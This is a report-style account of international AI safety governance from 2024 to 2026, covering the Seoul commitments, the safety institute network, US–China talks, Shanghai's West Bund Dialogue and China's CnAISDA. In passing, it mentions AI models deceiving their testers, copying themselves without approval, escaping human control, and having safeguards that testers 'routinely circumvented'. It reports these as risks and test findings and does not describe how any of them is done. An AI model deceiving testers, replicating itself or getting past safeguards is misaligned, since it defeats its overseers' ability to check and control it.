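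These passages resemble the red lines that Chinese and Western scientists had drawn in Beijing two months earlier, which also covered weapons, deception and unapproved replication. The ministers did not cite the scientists, and experts in several countries were discussing the same dangers, so the similarity does not prove that the scientists influenced the ministers. Thirteen signatories of the red lines came from Chinese institutions, but the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' text.

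### What the companies promised

The only Chinese signatory in Seoul was a company, Zhipu AI. It was one of sixteen developers that agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had secured. Most of the developers were American, but they also included Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, had already signed the Beijing red lines, which did not bind his firm. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, but Zhipu made them as a company. ByteDance, whose head of research had also signed in Beijing, was not among the sixteen.

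Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would handle severe risks, by the summit in France. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a company had to do the following:

- assess the risks of its frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how it had chosen them;
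- say which safeguards would keep a model below those thresholds;
- refuse to develop or release a model if no safeguard could do so.

A company might decide, for instance, not to tolerate a model that enabled an untrained person to make a biological weapon. It would then test each new model for that ability. If a model came too close to having it, the company would add safeguards and test again, and if those failed, it would have to stop.

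The companies also promised to make named people responsible for this work and to report publicly on their progress. They could withhold information if publishing it would increase the risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit. They could also change their approach if they explained why.

The commitments relied on thresholds that each company set for itself, so two companies could keep the same promise while tolerating very different dangers. The text provided for no penalty or common auditor. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quotes several Chinese experts who welcomed the commitments, including Yi Zeng, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, who said that thresholds "need to be interoperable". Bengio also welcomed the commitments but said that regulation would have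 to accompany them.

The companies agreed to take advice on their thresholds from trusted outsiders, including, where appropriate, their "home governments" (those of the countries where they had their headquarters). Zhipu would therefore consult the Chinese government, and OpenAI the US government. Neither company had to show anything to the other's government. This probably made it easier for a Chinese company to join, but it gave neither government a new way to check what the other country's company was doing.

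The British government added more companies to its list as late as 7 February 2025, the month the frameworks fell due.

### The network of safety institutes

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network of safety institutes at the Seoul summit. The countries that had signed the Statement of Intent were the obvious candidates for membership, but the final list differed slightly. *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Germany and Italy had been potential members. In September 2024 Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced that Kenya would take the final spot instead.

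The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Kenya had not signed the leaders' text, so not signing did not by itself keep a country out. China's exclusion looks more like a political choice than the result of a rule.

The network met for the first time in San Francisco in November 2024, with the American institute as chair. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the event as a technical working meeting. Company staff, academics and scientists from governments outside the network also attended.

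Before the meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes had led the network's first joint test. They examined Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from the American company Meta, for general academic knowledge, performance in several languages and "closed-domain" hallucination, where a model generates information that is not in the text it is working from. The main lesson was that small differences in how testers set up an evaluation could change the result, so two institutes might disagree about the same model without either making an obvious mistake.

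None of those subjects was especially dangerous, and the network called the exercise a pilot for a larger one before the summit in France. The American and British institutes did the more sensitive work together, and earlier that week had published preliminary findings on the biological and cyber abilities of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. TIME reported that both institutes found the model's safeguards could be "routinely circumvented".

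The members also agreed that risk assessments should have six qualities, including transparency and reproducibility. Governments and foundations promised more than $11 million for research on synthetic content (AI-generated images, sound and text), which people can use for fraud or sexual abuse. South Korea promised the most, $7.2 million over four years.

TIME called China's absence from the network notable. In a recorded message to the meeting, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, said the Chinese Communist Party must not "write the rules of the road". On the same day, the Chinese company DeepSeek announced a reasoning model that observers thought was the first to rival OpenAI's o1. The institutes were developing common tests for frontier models but had no way to involve China, which was producing some of the strongest competitors.

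### Geneva: two agendas

The Geneva talks were the only official meeting in 2024 devoted to possible cooperation between the United States and China on AI risk. They resulted from a November 2023 summit in Woodside, California, where Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments' experts should meet.

American and Chinese officials met on 14 May 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reported that roughly nine officials from each side talked for seven hours in a hotel. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation, which also included Commerce Department officials, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Yang Tao, who ran the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. Its members came from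 the foreign, science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

The official topic was AI risk and safety, but the Americans also complained about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese complained about American restrictions, chiefly the export controls that stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips. They also argued that the United Nations should lead global AI governance, according to Geopolitechs' translation of their official account. TechCentral's *US, China to discuss AI risks amid nuclear war fears* (2024) reported that American officials had stressed beforehand that Washington's policies were not open to negotiation. The two sides issued no joint statement and made no decisions.

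*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that four people who attended the meeting described it as a disappointment. They said the Chinese officials had dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. China had endorsed a declaration about catastrophic harm and problems of control at Bletchley only six months before. Either its government took those risks less seriously than the declaration suggested, or it did not want to discuss them with a country that was restricting its access to chips.

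Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought both were true. He told The Times that the Chinese saw extreme risks as somewhat abstract because they were focused on putting AI to use across their economy, and that they naturally regarded any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubted that China was uninterested in building the most powerful systems or unaware of their risks. He pointed out that its technologists follow American AI closely.

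The choice of delegates may have made matters worse. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted an end to export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* instead faults both governments for relying on generalists from diplomatic and security offices. The official lists don't fully match either account. Both lead American delegates worked on technology policy, and China sent people from its science and industry ministries as well as diplomats. But neither government's list mentions a body whose main job was testing frontier models.

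### Why there was no second round under Biden

The most likely explanation is that the two governments wanted different things and then ran out of time. China wanted relief from export controls, but the United States rejected any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would ease those controls in return for Chinese safety measures. That left Beijing with less reason to return to the talks quickly. Sullivan believed that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, sincerely supported the dialogue but expected it to develop over a long period and felt much less urgency than the Americans did.

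Biden had only eight months left in office after Geneva, and his party lost the presidential election in November. Sullivan urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue, but he says they did not seem particularly interested. The Asia Society blames the channel's staffing for its failure to survive the change of government, since no institution with technical expertise and authority over frontier models was responsible for the talks. This explains fairly well why the dialogue ended in 2025, but less well why the same officials did not meet again in 2024. The two governments did not return to the idea until 2026.

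Even so, Sullivan argues in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the Geneva talks were worthwhile. He concedes that they produced no significant results but says the two sides identified critical risks that needed more work.

### One sentence on nuclear weapons

The two governments reached one agreement before Biden left office. On 16 November 2024, he and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and agreed that there must be "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary made the same point.

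The sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Sullivan said this was difficult because China distrusts American proposals for reducing risk and because Russia, China's partner, had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. By agreeing, China visibly departed from Russia's position. A reporter at Sullivan's briefing pointed out that China had refused to sign a similar pledge from a meeting in Seoul a few months earlier. Sullivan would not speculate about why China's position had changed.

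The readout covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times described the agreement more broadly, writing that the two countries had agreed to keep AI out of nuclear command and control, which would include the systems that detect attacks and pass on orders. Under the readout's wording, a country could let AI analyse radar data or recommend a response, as long as a person made the final choice. The leaders also did not set up a way to check compliance.

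Sullivan did not think anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), he presented the statement as a basic principle on which the two countries could build. Asked whether Trump would carry it out, he said he had received no assurances. The statement therefore remained a public position of both governments after the meeting, but there was no body or channel to maintain it.

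### What Chinese participants could do

China's influence varied greatly from one meeting to another, as the table shows.

| Meeting | Chinese participant | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, first day | The government | Join the discussion and endorse the declaration |
| Bletchley, testing session | None listed | Nothing |
| Seoul, government texts | None among the signatories | Nothing on record |
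| Seoul, company commitments | Zhipu AI | Set its own thresholds and write its own safety framework |
| Geneva | Officials from six bodies | Co-chair the talks and raise export controls |
| Lima | President Xi | Accept or refuse the wording on nuclear weapons |
| San Francisco | Not a member of the network | No part in setting its priorities |

Chinese officials had the most power when an agreement required their consent. Biden needed Xi's agreement in Lima, and the Bletchley declaration needed China's because it was meant to include both leading AI powers. These agreements were less detailed because every sentence had to be acceptable to both Beijing and Washington. The groups that excluded China could move on to methods for testing models, but their plans did not cover Chinese models.

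Geneva was the only one of the AI meetings that Chinese officials helped to run. There they could raise their main grievance directly with the Americans responsible for technology policy, but they could not get them to negotiate over it.

The IDAIS scientists were both specific and inclusive, partly because nobody at their meetings had to make commitments on behalf of a government. Zhipu's position was between theirs and the officials'. It could not make commitments for China, but it was the only Chinese participant in the official meetings to take on a specific task with a deadline.

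## The West Bund Dialogue from July 2024: founders, charter and record

In July 2024, 29 Chinese institutions founded the West Bund Dialogue (西岸对话) in Shanghai, describing it as a dialogue network for AI safety and governance. Foreign governments had convened the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, which Chinese participants attended as guests.

The main source is the founders' leaflet, Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *西岸对话*, which lists the founders and includes a short charter with four principles and four lines of work. It is good evidence of what the founders intended. Web and news searches up to December 2026 found no other document that mentions the network by name, so there is hardly any evidence of what the founders did afterwards.

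### Shanghai in July 2024

The West Bund is a riverside area in Xuhui, a district of Shanghai with a large AI industry. According to the Science and Technology Commission of Shanghai Municipality, nearly a hundred start-ups working on large AI models had moved into one innovation hub there, and more than 200 companies in the same business had gathered around it. The area has long been connected with the World AI Conference (WAIC), the annual trade fair and conference that Shanghai has hosted since 2018. Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*, a collection of speeches from the first WAIC, gives the West Bund as the conference's location. Xuhui's acting chief, Wang Hua, attended the city's press briefing before the 2024 conference, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2024).

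WAIC 2024 ran from 4 to 6 July and was the first to include a high-level meeting on global AI governance. The Shanghai newspaper Wen Hui Bao (2024) wrote that the six earlier conferences had concentrated on development and that this was the first to clearly display the label "AI governance". Premier Li Qiang spoke at the opening. *AI Safety in China*, a review of 2024 by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, reports that ministers and other delegates from more than thirty countries discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety at a roundtable.

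At the opening ceremony Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, announced the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. The official English text, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), has five parts, which deal in turn with development, safety, governance, public participation and quality of life. Lu Chuanying, a specialist at the Shanghai Institute for International Studies, said that few other AI initiatives put the development of the industry before security, as Jin and Qian (2024), in *Shanghai to Promote Safe AI Development, Become Leading Hub*, reported. (The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so translations of the same text often differ.)

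The Shanghai Declaration's section on safety is mostly about data protection, hacking, disinformation and crime. It encourages countries to test AI systems according to their level of risk and to keep decisions and supervision under human control. The declaration requires AI to be controllable but, unlike the Seoul ministers' statement of six weeks earlier, does not discuss how people might lose control of it or mention biological or chemical weapons.

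The declaration also calls on countries to avoid "technical barriers" and distribute AI infrastructure fairly, probably in part a reference to the American chip controls that Chinese officials had complained about in Geneva. It supports the United Nations as the main channel for AI governance and asks for developing countries to have a stronger voice. The official text lists no signatories, sets no deadlines, and makes no body responsible for carrying it out.

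These themes come from China's Global AI Governance Initiative. President Xi Jinping announced the Initiative in October 2023 at the Belt and Road Forum, a Beijing meeting about China's overseas infrastructure programme, in the same week that the IDAIS scientists first met at Ditchley. It calls for all countries to have equal rights and opportunities in AI under equal rules, and it gives particular attention to developing countries. People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, called WAIC 2024 an important step towards implementing the Initiative (*2024 World AI Conference Governing AI for Good and for All*, 2024). The political scientist Cai Cuihong likewise described the Shanghai Declaration as an extension of it (*China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, 2024).

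The founders of the West Bund Dialogue presented it as part of the same policy. Their charter quotes the Initiative's call to give equal weight to development and safety, build consensus through dialogue and create open, fair and effective governance. From this they conclude that China needs a platform where government, industry, universities and research institutes can talk. The quotation does not show that the central government asked for the network, since any Chinese institution launching an AI project in 2024 had good reason to cite Xi's policy. The charter does not mention WAIC or the Shanghai Declaration.

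### Twenty-nine founders, all Chinese

The leaflet lists seven lead founders and 22 co-founders. The lead founders are Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Internet Society of China, the Xuhui district government, the China Internet Governance Forum, a video technology laboratory belonging to the state broadcaster, and a Tsinghua University centre for industrial development and environmental governance. The table groups all 29 by type.

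| Type | Number | Founders |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and their units | 18 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and three of its units; four units of Peking University; two each of Tsinghua and Xiamen; one each of six other universities |
| Companies and their research arms | 5 | Huawei; research arms of Alibaba, Tencent, SenseTime and China Mobile |
| Internet governance bodies | 2 | Internet Society of China; China Internet Governance Forum |
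| Other research institutes | 2 | Shanghai AI Laboratory; an institute named after Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district |
| Local government | 1 | Xuhui district |
| State broadcaster | 1 | China Media Group's video laboratory |

All the founders are Chinese. The China Internet Governance Forum comes closest to an international body because it is the national counterpart of a United Nations forum, but its members and concerns are also Chinese.

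The list of 29 founders is also less broad than it looks. The 18 university entries belong to only ten universities, and four of the entries are from Shanghai Jiao Tong University: the university itself, its schools of public affairs and artificial intelligence, and its institute for urban governance. If each university and company counts once, there are 21 founders.

Judging by their names, 15 of the 16 university units among the co-founders work on public administration, policy, law or digital governance. The exception is Jiao Tong's school of artificial intelligence. By contrast, most participants at the first IDAIS meeting were computer scientists. A group like this is well suited to writing rules for local officials and companies, but it would need help to judge whether a particular model could copy itself or deceive its testers.

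Much of that help would have to come from Shanghai AI Laboratory. *Profile Shanghai AI Lab driving both AI safety and development*, by MERICS, a Berlin think tank that studies China, describes the laboratory as one of the state-backed institutes that are among the leaders in Chinese AI research and, increasingly, in governance. Its director, Zhou Bowen, described what he called the AI 45° law in a speech at WAIC 2024. On a graph with AI capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, progress follows a 45-degree line if the two grow at the same pace. Zhou thought progress could stray from the line for a while, but a long period below it would be dangerous and a long period above it would hold back development. He said the world was well below the line, because capability was growing exponentially while safety work remained scattered and usually came after the fact.

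Zhou also described three stages of safety research, according to *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* (Gao, Ye and colleagues, 2024), a report in a Shanghai evening newspaper. In the first, developers train models to follow human preferences. In the second, researchers intervene in a system to find out what causes its behaviour. In the third, the system itself examines the likely effects of its actions. Zhou said that most current methods belonged to the first stage. His law closely resembles the passage on development and safety that the charter quotes from the Initiative, but it is more demanding because it provides a way to tell when safety has fallen behind.

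The companies have a direct stake in AI rules, and several of them build large models. But Alibaba and Tencent joined through their in-house think tanks, which do not decide what the companies release. Only Huawei joined as a company. The list does not include Zhipu AI or ByteDance, whose executives had signed the IDAIS red lines at a meeting in Beijing that March. It also does not include the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which hosted that meeting.

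Xuhui's district government is the only government among the founders. It can offer land, money and venues but has no power over national AI policy or foreign relations. No ministry took part in its own name. A meeting between the founders and foreign experts might count as track 1.5, since a Chinese official could attend, but that official would probably know more about attracting companies to the district than about negotiating with the US government.

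### The four principles

The public principle commits the founders to openness, inclusion and wide benefit. They want to build a credible way for separate institutions to share what they know about AI risks and learn from each other's attempts to manage them. In practice, a university that found a weakness in a company's model would need a safe way to report it, and the company would need some reason to listen.

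Under the scientific principle, governance should follow the way AI develops. Scientists, engineers, companies and regulators would gradually learn about safety as they built and used the technology, and they would agree more as they learned. Xue Lan, who heads a Tsinghua institute among the co-founders, took a similar position at WAIC 2024. Shi (2024) reported in *双轮并行，“发展治理”成核心共识* that Xue argued for patience with new applications and for leaving more to the market, and warned that rules made too far in advance could depress the industry's expectations. Gradual learning works best when early mistakes are small, but the IDAIS scientists feared a mistake that nobody could correct, so they wanted developers to prove a model safe beforehand.

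The responsibility principle allows for several kinds of rule, some more binding than others, with stricter duties for greater risks. The founders want these duties to be "incentive-compatible", an economics term for rules that are in people's own interest to follow. For example, a company might gain access to other members' safety tests only if it contributed one of its own. The founders also want to protect such shared resources from misuse, which is sensible because attackers can learn what to try from a test for dangerous abilities.

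Under the agile principle, rules should change as risks change. The participants would start from broad agreement, respond quickly to new dangers and revise their response as they learned from the results. Xue also recommended agile governance that week, along with more spending on safety research. The idea suits a fast-moving technology, but the founders do not explain who would decide that a rule had failed.

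All four principles are about method. The charter mentions risks and complex challenges in general terms, but it does not describe any particular danger, such as AI-assisted weapons or loss of control, and it sets no red lines or thresholds. The broad language probably made it easier for a telecoms company, a law centre and a district government to join the same project, but it also means nobody could say when a founder had broken the charter.

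### Four promises and what they would take

The founders promise to form a broad and stable structure for cooperation and to use it for four kinds of work.

They begin with regular dialogue among government, industry, universities and research institutes, which would respond to new technology and widen their agreement over time. Somebody would have to set dates, choose topics, invite participants and keep a record so that each session could build on the last. To respond quickly, for example if a new model could run a cyberattack unaided, the organisers would also need a way to call a meeting at short notice and get information from the developer.

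The most specific promise is to share knowledge and tools. The founders plan a platform where institutions would exchange model cases, standards and policy tools and review each other's work. They hope for a "comedy of the commons", a play on the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource by overusing it. Knowledge can instead become more valuable as more people use and improve it. But a company that described a serious failure in one of its systems would help its competitors and perhaps alarm its customers. The platform would also need editors, reviewers and rules about who could read what. The charter describes its users as "relevant domestic institutions", so even this resource is primarily for China.

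The founders also promise to teach people about AI and its governance. They want to narrow gaps in knowledge and in the ability to govern, bring AI into many more industries and promote "new quality productive forces", an official slogan for growth based on advanced technology. These aims are at least as much about spreading AI as about making it safe. The founders would need teachers, course materials and a clear audience, because a regulator who inspects models needs different lessons from a factory manager who buys one.

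Only the last promise is international. The founders said they would take part in dialogues with other countries, summarise Chinese experience, compare it with foreign practice and become an effective "window" between China and the outside world. To do this, they would need translation, foreign partners willing to come back, and an agenda that both sides had helped to choose. The leaflet is little use for recruiting such partners because everything except the network's name is in Chinese.

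The charter does not provide for a secretariat, a chair or a budget, has no rules on joining, leaving or voting, and sets no date for a first session. A foreign university that wanted to join would not know whom to ask or whether it was eligible, and the 29 founders would have no agreed way to approve a joint text. Pugwash had a committee to run it, and IDAIS has the Safe AI Forum. Shanghai Jiao Tong University is the obvious candidate for that role here, since it holds four of the 29 places and its school of public affairs keeps the leaflet on its website, but the charter gives it no special duties.

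The West Bund Dialogue began with a page of intentions, as many networks do before working out the details. The question is whether it went on to work them out.

### The public record since July 2024

No public record has emerged that the West Bund Dialogue has held a later session, released a report or tool under its name, included a foreign participant or added a new member. Accounts of its launch are also scarce. Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan, who both lead founding institutions, spoke on the opening day of WAIC 2024, and the press reported their speeches without mentioning the network.

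The founders may still have been active. Some may have posted notices on their own websites that general searches miss, and they may have met in private, as participants in track 2 dialogues often do. Privacy would explain the lack of reported sessions better than the lack of publications, because a shared standard or a literacy course is useful only if people outside the network can find it.

The founders have been active under other names. On the first day of WAIC 2024, Xue's institute hosted a forum on governing frontier AI, with speakers including Andrew Yao of IDAIS and Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University. The organisers released a white paper of Chinese case studies on AI in medicine, manufacturing, transport and finance, according to SHINE's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024). Under its charter, the Dialogue is meant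 to collect model cases, but this white paper came from the forum.

Shanghai AI Laboratory was meanwhile helping a group in the Cyber Security Association of China write a standard for testing the safety of generative AI. Qiao Yu, one of the laboratory's leading scientists, described this work on 5 July 2024 at a forum run by Concordia AI (2024). Again, a founder was producing what the network had promised, but through an organization that already had a procedure for writing standards.

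The Concordia AI forum is also the best comparison for the promise of international exchange, because it took place in the same city and month. At least eleven speakers came from institutions outside mainland China, including Yoshua Bengio, Singapore's chief AI officer Ruimin He, and Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. Four people from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two from Shanghai Jiao Tong University also spoke.

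A panel of Chinese and American researchers agreed that existing methods of aligning models with human intentions could not ensure that the models were safe. Meserole called for shared definitions of terms such as "red-teaming", which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Ji Weidong, a Jiao Tong law professor, supported devoting a third of AI research and development to safety, the IDAIS figure, while Ya-Qin Zhang suggested 10%.

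Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposed a form of cooperation he called "safety in parallel". Experts in China and the United States would compare good practice, and each country would improve its own rules without waiting for their leaders to sign an agreement. The West Bund charter would suit this approach well, since its founders wanted to compare Chinese and foreign practice and had no power to negotiate for their government, though they would still have needed foreign counterparts.

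Founders continued to work with foreign partners. On 18 July 2026 Xue's institute brought together more than 300 people from governments, UN agencies, universities, companies and civil society at WAIC, according to *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance. The institute's programme, *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026), lists Huawei as co-organiser and the Chinese offices of the UN Development Programme and UNICEF among the supporters. Two co-founders of the West Bund Dialogue therefore worked together on an international forum two years after the Dialogue's launch, but under the institute's name.

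The table sets this work beside the four promises.

| Promise | Record under the network's name | Comparable work by founders elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | No session found | Tsinghua's forums at WAIC in 2024 and 2026 |
| Shared knowledge and tools | No report, standard or tool found | Tsinghua's white paper; Shanghai AI Laboratory's work on a testing standard |
| AI literacy | No course or event found | A public lecture in Shenzhen in June 2026 by Jia Kai, vice dean of Jiao Tong's school of public affairs |
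| Exchange with other countries | No foreign participant or partner found | Speakers at Concordia AI's forum; UN supporters at Tsinghua's forum in 2026 |

The lecture reported in Shenzhen Daily's *AI's Next Chapter* (2026) shows only that one of the founders' scholars teaches the public about AI governance. The forums are better evidence because they suggest why the network might have gone quiet. Its strongest members already had their own staff, sponsors and invitations, so holding a session through a 29-member network with no budget would have been more work than adding one to an existing programme. This is a guess based on the founders' behaviour, and no founder has publicly explained what happened.

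### Other meetings and bodies in Shanghai

The West Bund Dialogue network shares its name with a conference district, so other events are easily mistaken for its sessions. The district was one of the three venues of WAIC 2025, according to China Daily (2025). A panel on AI safety there in July 2025 could accurately be described as a dialogue at the West Bund without having any connection with the network. The founders could also hold a session of the West Bund Dialogue in Beijing. The organiser's name is therefore a better way to identify the network's sessions than the location.

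The West Bund Dialogue is separate from several other AI governance forums and initiatives in Shanghai in 2024 that might be mistaken for it. SHINE counted ten forums on AI ethics and governance at WAIC 2024, and its *Record 300,000 visitors attend World AI Conference* (2024) reported that Shanghai opened an AI Security Governance Lab on the last day. At Concordia AI's forum, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences introduced the Chinese AI Safety Network. The World Laureates Association's forum on AI governance brought scientists to the city that October, according to China Daily's *Developing global AI governance framework highlighted at WLA forum* (2024).

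The meetings of July 2025 are the most likely to cause confusion, because Chinese and foreign scientists signed a text called the "Shanghai Consensus" at a dialogue on the sidelines of that year's WAIC. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the signing. The dialogue was a meeting of IDAIS, which has its own organisers and funders. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a separate coalition with its hub at Tsinghua, held a plenary session on AI safety at the same conference. Its Chinese name literally means "network", according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* The World AI Cooperation Organization is a body of states. Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC* reports that 29 countries agreed to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026, and the West Bund Dialogue also has 29 founders.

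Chinese convenors can hold a dialogue with a foreign partner and publish a result. The World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation that meets every year in the town of Wuzhen, has an AI safety and governance programme led by Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge. They released a report on a global framework for AI safety at the Wuzhen summit on 8 November 2025, according to China Daily (2025). By comparison, only the list of founders is on record for the West Bund Dialogue.

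## China's AI safety association and its foreign contacts, 2025–2026

When the new AI safety institutes first met as a network, in San Francisco in November 2024, a few Chinese experts joined some of the meetings, but China had no institute to send. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project, lists explanations that observers offered in private. The Chinese bureaucracy might have been slow, the organisers might have wanted only like-minded partners, or officials in Beijing might have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute that nobody then invited. British or Singaporean testers who wanted to compare results with China therefore had no obvious counterpart to contact.

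In February 2025 a group of Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) in Paris to be that office.

### Five possible counterparts

Several Chinese institutions were already doing similar work. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024) used public sources to find government-linked bodies that resembled the American and British AI safety institutes, and identified five as the most promising for foreigners to approach.

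| Candidate | What it is | Best suited to | Later joined CnAISDA? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Think tank within the industry ministry | Testing models | Yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research laboratory | Research, testing and international cooperation | Yes |
| TC260 | Committee of the national standards body | Standards | No |
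| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | International cooperation | Yes, through Tsinghua |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | State-backed developer | International cooperation | Yes |

A foreign institute could have approached each of these Chinese bodies about a different subject, but none had a mandate to speak for China. They also meant different things by safety. CAICT's testing platform checked models' answers for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality", and apparently for signs of an AI demanding rights. An early TC260 document on testing generative AI mentioned deception and biological weapons as long-term risks. The draft national standard based on that document omitted both risks, as did the final version of April 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*.

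### How the experts built it

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, is the fullest history of the association. It draws on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese documents, and traces the idea to the British and American institutes announced around the Bletchley summit. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who campaigns on AI risk, prompted a discussion of a Chinese institute, and several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically.

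At the Third Plenum a month later, the Communist Party's leaders made an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" one of their goals for the next five years. The official commentary mentioned risks to jobs, privacy and international relations, so the goal was not obviously about frontier AI. Some people still took it as a sign that the leadership might care about frontier safety.

Several groups then seemed to bid for the role. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who already had a Chinese AI Safety Network, showed a slide at the United Nations in September 2024 with the name "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". He later led an institute for the city of Beijing. There was no official announcement for months.

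CnAISDA is a coalition, which spared the government from choosing among competing institutions. It has eight founding members: Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Institute of Automation at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, BAAI, Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). Shanghai AI Laboratory and units of the two universities had also helped found the West Bund Dialogue. Zeng's Beijing institute did not join, but Zeng is listed among CnAISDA's experts.

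CCID was the unexpected member of the group. It belongs to the industry ministry, coordinates more than twenty organisations, including the semiconductor industry's association, and has a branch that serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest that it might provide administrative support or represent industrial development in a group otherwise made up mostly of people interested in safety.

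The association's most prominent figures had influence long before it existed. Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner and IDAIS founder, said at WAIC in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue Lan advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, publicly championed the association, although its website did not list her. All three work at Tsinghua, the centre of the network, as does the person who answers CnAISDA's telephone.

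At its launch on 11 February, the association presented six proposals for international cooperation. It wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for governance, and national safety institutes to share their methods and discuss common risks. It also called for scientific agreement on red lines and for early-warning thresholds for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks", language also used in the IDAIS statements. The Chinese text was unusually direct compared with the announcements France and India had made of their own institutes a month earlier, which did not mention losing control of AI.

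### Government backing and its limits

From the start, the association claimed official support. The Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) describes it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute, formed with government support to represent "the Chinese side" in dealings with institutes abroad. Fu made much the same claim in a newspaper article. Both claims came from the association's own people, and no official had yet confirmed the government's support.

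On 26 July 2025, Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre for innovation at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, publicly confirmed that several institutions had established CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI noted that he was the first official to do so. Singer and colleagues had guessed a month earlier that the commission might be the sponsor. Huo's remark shows that the government approves of the association, but not which ministry supervises it or what it has the authority to decide.

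In 2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research team or budget of its own, whereas the British institute started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's website was only in English. Its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

CnAISDA does not test models itself, though some of its members do. Foreign observers had expected the Third Plenum's "supervision system" to produce a body that examined frontier models domestically. By October 2025, according to AI Frontiers, the result was more of a platform for engagement. In mid-2026, Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* still found no Chinese body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier models. It listed CnAISDA as one technical network among many ministries and agencies with a stake in the matter.

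### What Chinese companies promised

Huo was speaking at a three-hour session that CnAISDA organised at WAIC 2025, the conference's first main session devoted explicitly to AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yao also spoke, and CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Yu then led the release of voluntary promises for Chinese companies.

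Under CAICT's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a company promises to:

- put a named leader and a specialist team in charge of safety, and set baselines for acceptable risk;
- have experts attack each model to find its weaknesses before releasing or updating it;
- protect training data from tampering and customers' data from leaks;
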